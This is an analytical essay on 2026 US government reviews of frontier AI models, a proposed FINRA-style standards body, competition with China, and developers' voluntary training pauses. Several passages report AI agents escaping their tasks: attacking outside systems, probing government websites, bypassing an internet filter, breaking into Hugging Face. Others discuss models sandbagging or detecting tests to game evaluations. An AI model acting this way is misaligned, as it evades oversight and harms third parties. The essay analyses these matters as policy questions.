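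The interruption lasted 19 days, from the directive to the return of Fable 5. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the same figure, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners when Fable 5 returned.

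### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

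The preview opened on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that about 20 organisations were approved. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them. OpenAI complied with some reluctance, explaining in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from customers and from people defending against cyberattacks.

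CAISI tested the model again during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. After the public launch on 9 July, Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He also praised the government's technical abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports. Neither he nor the government has listed the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the review made the model.

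The delay was probably at most 13 days, the time between the preview and the launch. It was that long only if OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the launch. It might have done some of that testing after a public release, or it might have waited for the results anyway.

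Officials were also involved for much longer than the release was delayed. They were discussing it with OpenAI by 12 June, at least 27 days before the public launch. For the first 14 of those days, OpenAI was still preparing the preview, so a review that officials could describe as lasting a month may have delayed the product by two weeks or less.

Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for the launch. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The official was right about the law, since the government had made a request of OpenAI, not a demand, and the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

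But OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. If it had refused the request, the Commerce Department could have tried to use the same export powers on GPT-5.6. De Mooy thinks companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School, who calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". Ball and Iwry's description fits OpenAI's behavior better than the White House's description does, although no company has tested what would happen if it refused.

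### Sales, internal use and training

The two interventions affected sales much more than development:

| Activity | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Public sales | Fable 5 off sale for 19 days, with older Claude models still available | Public launch up to 13 days late, with about 20 organisations using the preview at first |
| Internal use | Forbidden for foreign staff until 30 June, with no reported limit for American staff | No reported limit |
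| Training | No reported limit | No reported limit |

The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees is the only part of either intervention known to have restricted research. Suppose a third of a company's researchers were foreign nationals and each did 20% more work with the new model than with the old one. Losing the new model would cut their output by a sixth. Over 18 days, the whole company would lose the equivalent of one day's research (18 × 1/3 × 1/6). These numbers are invented, but much larger ones would still give a loss of a few days.

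An order could do far more damage if it covered a model still in training. Foreign researchers could not work on the model, so the export control would also regulate development. The June directive named two finished models, and there is no sign that it interrupted work on others. Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

The 19-day interruption is about a tenth of a six-month lead measured by public releases alone, and the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 is about 7%. Delays of this size do not add up from one model to the next as long as training continues. The lost revenue could matter more, but neither company has published how much it lost.

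The delays benefited American rivals first. From 26 to 30 June, the public could buy neither company's newest flagship model. Fable 5 was then on sale for eight days before GPT-5.6 joined it, and Axios reports that some people who tested both preferred Fable. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch. Such competition makes a developer reluctant to wait alone, and it would have existed without China.

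### Chinese models in the same weeks

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Neither company could have built its model in response to the American delays, because training takes months. A delay of two or three weeks could only have changed how much attention the Chinese models received and how many customers tried them.

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that use of Chinese open models had "surged in recent weeks" on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among many companies' models. Chinese models held several of the top places in OpenRouter's ranking. These figures appeared while Fable 5 was off the market, so people who believe that safety reviews drive customers to Chinese companies could cite them as evidence.

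Axios links the rise to companies' efforts to spend less on AI, and the timing supports that explanation. The article appeared just after the limited preview of GPT-5.6 began, so GPT-5.6's delay cannot explain growth in the weeks before. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after only three days on public sale, so customers had little time to come to depend on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The release of GLM-5.2 also gave customers a reason to try a Chinese model. Users of one marketplace, where switching is easy, may not behave like the large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

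The withdrawal may still have had an effect. A better test would compare Fable 5 customers with similar customers who had not used it, looking at which models each group chose before and after 12 June. If only the Fable 5 customers moved to Chinese models, the withdrawal would be the likely cause. No such comparison has appeared, and a rise in total use across OpenRouter is not a substitute for one.

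The withdrawal may do more harm by weakening customers' trust than through the 19 days themselves. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. A foreign company that drew the same conclusion might choose a model whose weights it can keep on its own servers, and many of the best of those are Chinese. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats claimed in August that the administration's unclear rules were already sending American companies elsewhere for AI. They blamed unpredictability, not slow safety tests.

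### The quarrel among Trump's allies

Sacks protested publicly after the request to OpenAI. He recalled that Trump had declared a global AI race a year earlier and decided to win it by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote on X. He had helped delay the May draft, but the administration was now restricting releases more firmly than the draft had proposed.

Many in the industry shared his alarm. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, told Axios that AI had progressed quickly because labs kept overtaking one another, and he counted the new restrictions among the most important changes in AI in four years. The investor Paul Kedrosky called them "hugely bearish", meaning that shares in AI companies might be worth less if the government could delay their most valuable products. If investors agreed, developers would find it harder to raise money for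 chips.

Others objected mainly to the lack of rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was important as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Anthropic, which had lost the most, still wanted strong regulation that set out the government's role and treated all frontier developers alike.

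Sobhan reports that the administration justified its approach by the danger that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models. On the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Rivalry with China was therefore a reason both to release a model, because Sacks feared that Chinese companies would overtake American ones, and to hold it back, because security officials feared that China would use it.

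These events weaken the claim that fear of China always makes officials resist safety rules. In May that fear helped Sacks and his allies postpone an order and may have helped shorten its review period. In June it helped justify restrictions that no published safety rule required. The restrictions dealt with cybersecurity, though, and the same officials might have been less willing to delay a model over a danger that did not involve a foreign enemy.

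The security argument also depends on American models being more dangerous than what China already has. The Axios article cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, but CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks. If the two evaluations were right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese users would have protected little. If CAISI was right, a 19-day delay could have given defenders some time, provided they could use the model while attackers could not. But Anthropic's security partners also lost access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks.

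### Later reviews

Forlini reports that on 21 July Google announced it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Google did not say how long officials had the model or whether the launch had waited for them. The public record therefore shows that a third developer took part, but the delay can be measured for only the other two. The August framework makes delays harder to measure because it does not commit anyone to publishing when a review begins or ends.

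De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but asks for published thresholds and fixed time limits. She points out that export rules have long set public limits for encryption and computer hardware while officials kept their assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could list the cyber capabilities that trigger a review and leave the tests themselves classified. Companies would know whether to plan for a wait. Rep. Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, told Nolan that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hassabis had already proposed moving oversight further from the intelligence agencies, to a permanent standards body funded by industry.

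## The proposed Frontier AI Standards Body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls on the United States to set up an organisation to test the most capable models before release. Demis Hassabis published the essay on 14 July 2026, five days after GPT-5.6 went on public sale, while still running Google DeepMind. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that he had spent months describing the plan to the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials. He called the government's improvised action against Anthropic in June "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted the new body to start work by the end of the year.

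Hassabis describes AI companies as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and says the frontier is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He does not mention China by name.

### What developers would have to do

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that most members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and that industry and government would also have seats. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract top specialists and buy enough computing power to test large models. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

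Developers' duties would grow in stages:

| Stage | What developers would do | What could wait |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release | Public release |
| Once the tests prove reliable | Pass the tests before deploying a frontier model in the US | Release in the US |
| If the dangers became serious enough | Slow down together | Training and research |

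Trump's June order also sets a thirty-day limit. Hassabis gives neither a time limit nor a date for the compulsory stage, when a developer whose model failed would have to fix it and try again. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would consult the developers when writing the first tests, then build enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret. Hassabis would also encourage companies to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and protect themselves against intruders.

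Neither of the first two stages would stop a company from training a model or using it internally. They would therefore interfere little with research, but the review would come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Only a coordinated slowdown would directly limit the speed of research. Hassabis mentions it in half a sentence and doesn't explain who would decide on it, how much companies would slow down, or how anyone would check that they had.

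### Which models would count as frontier

A model would count as frontier if it scored above thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which the body would choose and update. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead base their threshold on the number of operations used in training, and DeepSeek's V3 used only about 3% of that number. Benchmarks would cover a capable model trained with so little computing power, wherever its developer was based. The drawback is that a company would learn a model's score only after training it, whereas it can estimate the computing power beforehand.

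A threshold that rises with the frontier could also exempt developers who trail it. Suppose the body set it at the level the best American model had reached three months earlier. A Chinese developer six months behind would always fall below it, and could sell its models in the United States without a review while every leading American model waited for one. A threshold set nine months behind the frontier would cover both. Hassabis doesn't say how close to the frontier a model would have to be to need a review.

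A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous after better models appear and the threshold moves past it. A fixed threshold for each dangerous capability would solve this problem, but over time it would also cover the start-ups and universities that Hassabis wants to exempt.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency for financial markets, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

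*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) emphasizes that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards written by the industry, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need a similar check. If a developer appealed, the dispute could last much longer than the 30-day review.

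A compulsory test for AI models would almost certainly need a new law. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, but the futures industry also has a self-regulatory body, which answers to a different agency. Both arrangements rest on statutes about financial markets, and Congress has not passed an equivalent for AI.

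FINRA's daily work also differs from what Hassabis proposes. It mainly polices how brokers treat their customers, and does not decide whether a share is safe to buy. A body that tests products before anyone can sell them is more like the FDA.

### The Treasury plan and what became of both

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Banks wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted more consistent treatment from the government. Under the plan, both industries would help set the safety standards. Nobody had settled how to fund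 the regulator, which tests it would use, or exactly what the SEC would do.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on the day of Bloomberg's report. Shares in AI companies fell, and the Chinese advance pushed the administration to work faster towards a system of oversight, which was meant to give American developers clearer and more predictable rules. Sacks blamed K3 on America "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. Yet Kahn reports that Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's idea and preferred it to direct government regulation. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also praised the idea.

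The White House drafted an executive order on a joint public-private regulator, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. None of these accounts makes clear whether the draft order was Bessent's plan or a separate one.

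The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to run the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

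| | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury-backed plan | The companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Yes, by an agency he does not name | SEC | None |
| Testing before release | By the body and federal agencies | Undecided | By outside testers, and perhaps by the body |
| Open models | Covered if they reach the frontier | Not reported | Mostly left out at first |
| Power to block a model | In the US market, at the second stage | Not reported | None announced |
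| Early December 2026 | Not adopted | Not adopted | Apparently not launched |

The companies' authority would also set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. Its planners disagreed about whether it should run tests itself, since CAISI already does. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after about three months.

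In early October Bessent told Axios that the laboratories should regulate themselves, according to El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*. He said America could not let the Chinese get ahead. HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter* reports that he told executives who wanted restrictions to slow down on their own. But competition from China was just as prominent in July, when he was helping to design a regulator, so it cannot alone explain his change of position. Opposition from Meta and Nvidia is a more likely reason, though much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources.

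Congress did not revive the idea before the November election. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a different design in October. NIST would write the standards, and independent auditors would check that a developer met them before it released a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell could now return as chair of the Senate's commerce committee. In the meantime, companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

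Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that at Buckingham Palace on 4 December he backed a set of voluntary AI principles and called for international standards.

### A four-month lead and a one-month review

How much of its lead the United States would lose under a standards body depends on what has to wait for review. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers lead by four months and each review takes one month.

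An American company finishes a model on 1 January, and a Chinese company matches it on 1 May. If only the American model has to wait a month for review, it comes out on 1 February, three months before the Chinese one. The next American model is ready on 1 July and comes out on 1 August, and the Chinese company matches it on 1 November, so the public gap is again three months. The gap falls from four months to three and then stays there, because the American engineers keep working during each review and keep their four-month lead in development.

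If the Chinese company also has to wait a month before selling in the United States, its first model reaches American customers on 1 June. The gap in the American market is four months, the same as without reviews. In other countries the Chinese model can go on sale on 1 May, so the gap is three months if the American company holds its model back worldwide, or four if it launches abroad on 1 January.

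Stopping training has a much larger effect. If American developers stop for one month in every five, they run at 80% of their normal pace. A follower at full pace gains a fifth of a month's progress every month, and draws level after:

4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

This assumes that the follower does all its own research. In Gan's simple model, a follower that at first gets 80% of its progress from diffusion gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and another 0.2 for each unit of the gap. When the leader slows to 0.8 units a month, the gap G settles where the two move at the same speed:

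0.2 + 0.2G = 0.8, so G = 3

The follower never draws level. The same model gives these results for other shares, with the gap in months of full-speed progress:

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Gap after 20 months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The follower moves ahead |
| 20% | 1.5 | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| 50% | 2.5 | The gap settles at 2.4 |
| 80% | 3.0 | The gap stays at about 3 |

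The last row is closest to Gan's uncertain estimate for China.

Diffusion would also reduce the effect of a delayed release. A follower can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use. If it copies only from released models, a one-month review also delays its training data by a month, and the public gap gradually widens again from three months towards four. Kahn mentions speculation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had been on public sale for only eight days when K3 appeared, so it is unlikely to have contributed much.

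A real review could take longer than a month if the body had too few testers, or add no delay if it ran alongside the company's own checks.

### Who would control the body

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Gomez competes with these companies, so he has a stake in the outcome. But three of the developers the proposed body would judge are also designing it and discussing who should lead it.

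Companies have used standards to shut out competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a standards association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law.

Hassabis proposes exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption protects a small company until one of its models crosses the threshold, when it would face the same tests as Google with far fewer staff to handle them. The companies' plan leaves out most open-model developers at first, so it would not slow them, but they might have little say in rules that later apply to them.

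The body might instead be too lenient towards the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement to credit ratings, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA guards against this by giving public representatives more board seats than industry. But public representatives can develop conflicts of interest too, so the article recommends using no industry money to define what counts as safe. Companies would fund shared testing equipment instead.

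Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own testers. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that an expert panel has since suggested that California consider assigning auditors itself. A draft federal bill that Anthropic privately showed to lawmakers would have let companies pay their own evaluators. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

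An industry can fund its regulator without controlling it. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but they cannot choose a different regulator if they dislike its decisions. A member of a voluntary AI authority, however, could leave, so the authority would find it hard to impose a long delay, even for a good reason.

### FINRA's own record

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year, which is a short trial. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG isn't a neutral observer, because it works with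 lawyers who bring and defend securities cases.

The campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight, and expects an AI equivalent without a similar agency overseeing it to be even weaker. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation could be a small part of a wider system of rules.

These complaints about leniency suggest that a body on FINRA's model might do too little for safety, but they are no reason to expect it to slow American developers. Hassabis's version would at least have a stronger penalty, because a company can't treat a ban from the American market as a business cost the way it can a fine.

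### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Companies can usually agree on a common safety test with little legal risk, but agreeing on when to release models or how fast to train them is much riskier, even if their purpose is safety.

Government supervision can reduce that risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally have been illegal, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates. If Congress passed a law putting an agency in charge of Hassabis's body, its members might have similar protection. The companies' own authority would have no agency supervising it, so it would be in a weak legal position to coordinate a slowdown, the one part of Hassabis's proposal that could significantly reduce the American lead.

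### Tests that developers can game

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them without making the model safer. It could also make the model deliberately underperform to stay below the frontier threshold. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That may be true of a company looking for customers, but less so of one in a hurry to release.

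Secret tests would make it harder for developers to train models specifically to pass them. They would not help if a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, a problem that China's TC260 also describes. The body would need to examine the model's reasoning as well as its answers, which may be why Hassabis wants developers to keep that reasoning readable.

Even honest results can mislead. The Council on Foreign Relations criticizes evaluators for often omitting how uncertain their scores are. For example, a model that succeeds at a cyberattack one time in five will still fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so a tester who ran only ten attempts might pass it as harmless. Running more attempts is more reliable but takes more time and computing power. A single test before release is also weak evidence about a system that its developer keeps changing.

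The standards body could become a security risk because its early access to every leading model would make it a major target for espionage. If a foreign state stole an unreleased model from it, the theft would reduce the US lead far more than any review would. The body could lower this risk by testing models on the developers' servers, but it would then depend on the companies for access.

### Open weights and Chinese developers

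Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Open weights would make the rules hard to enforce, as they would any market-access rule. He told Axios that within 18 months open models might have today's dangerous cyber abilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones. Bessent similarly warned that models with 80 or 90% of American capabilities but no safeguards could spread anywhere.

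Open weights therefore limit the safety benefits of a review more than they add to its drawbacks. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a review that kept a dangerous ability out of an American product might give defenders only a few months before an open model had it too. They could still use that time to repair software. Kahn also points out that a market-access rule would not cover a model that a government built for its own military.

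A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have a reason to submit its models. Other countries might also rely on American approval, as many do with the FDA's decisions about drugs. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that would strengthen the incentive. Under the proposal, countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and members of the European Union would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits.

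A Chinese company might not want to hand an unreleased model to a body that works with American security agencies, and Beijing might forbid it. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even American allies to hesitate before accepting an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards.

The body might not need a Chinese developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights, and a standards body could do the same before allowing American companies to host a model. Moonshot could still publish a successor to K3 without US approval, but an American cloud company would have to wait for the test before offering it.

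## Developers' pauses and the call to slow down together

No American authority has yet made a developer stop training a frontier model. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training after AI agents being tested attacked systems outside their tasks. Both companies already had written policies on when they would hold back, and those policies depend partly on what competitors do.

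### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became too capable for the company's security, "we will pause training" until the security caught up. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small.

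Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now commits the company to delay only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
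| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The promise in the first row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The last row shows the situation in the race argument and is not in the policy. A single careless developer with a comparable model, in California or in China, would cancel the promise in the second row.

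Competition from American developers would probably void these promises long before Chinese competition did. Anthropic and OpenAI put their flagship models on sale within a month of each other in the summer of 2026, while the best Chinese models were about six months behind. The July version also sets a high bar for "highly capable". A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

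The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason, unrelated to rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it.

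Anthropic softened the change in April by adding that it might pause in other situations. In the July text, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even if none of the listed situations applied. That leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, whereas the 2025 text committed it in advance.

OpenAI's and Google's policies also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that Google's adoption of the measures it describes may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

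OpenAI made an older, contrary promise in its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. The charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. With several companies so close together, it is hard to see which one OpenAI would assist.

### The July letter

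On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later quoted a count of 1,324 signatories and named Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

The letter asks for less than its title suggests. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and summarises its argument that no company or country can slow progress alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in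 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads it as a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace themselves "with essentially no further preparation", although preparation would make the rule cheaper and more effective. This is compatible with the letter, because the government can order an American company to slow down and send inspectors to check, but there is no agreed way to check a Chinese laboratory.

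Two days after the letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did slow down alone within three weeks, though only briefly.

### What stopped in August and September

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and news reports describe several separate interruptions. Some affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

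| Company | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Announced 7 August, length not given | Selected customers got the model from 3 September |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The pause ended |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | The run restarted |
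| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks, according to its post of 31 August | |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Announced by 25 September | To resume once OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |

The pause in late September was potentially the longest, because OpenAI set a condition for ending it but no date. According to the Press Trust of India, the trigger was a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra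 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses went further than the government's interventions in June, which delayed sales but left nearly all research alone. OpenAI stopped training and internal use, the activities that determine how soon the next model arrives, though no law required it to. It paused a few weeks after Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, so Chinese competition did not prevent a unilateral pause.

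But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or government orders shortly before the company planned to sell shares. A company that stops to fix a fault after its own agents escaped may still refuse to stop for a danger that has not yet appeared. The pauses were also partial, and OpenAI has not published how many of its researchers and chips moved to other work.

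### Whether a rival gained

Anthropic is the clearest candidate for a developer that gained from OpenAI's delays. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis scored both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on its index. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a week later that model led the index with 58. OpenAI had lost some training time in August, but Anthropic had also paused some of its training, and it must have been working on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause. The five-point difference could as easily reflect a better model as OpenAI's delays.

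Chinese developers show no consistent gain. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, a period that included OpenAI's August pauses. SiliconANGLE reported in late September that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its newest open model, about 12 points behind Opus 5.5. In November the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 18 points, assuming the scoring had not changed. LiveBench did show a narrower gap in October, but that comparison starts in May, well before the pauses.

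A two-week pause is too short to show up in such scores. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two weeks of progress at the frontier are worth:

14 × 2/52 ≈ 0.5 points

Two editions of the index differ by nearly that much, 0.4 points, in their scores for OpenAI's o1. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for those two weeks, nobody could have distinguished the loss from noise. By the same calculation, a three-month stop would lose about 3.5 points, which would probably show in the index. The pauses therefore support the modest claim that stopping for a few weeks did not visibly reduce America's lead, but they provide almost no evidence about a rule that lasted a year.

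### Amodei's three steps

In September, between OpenAI's two main pauses, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should agree to slow down. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

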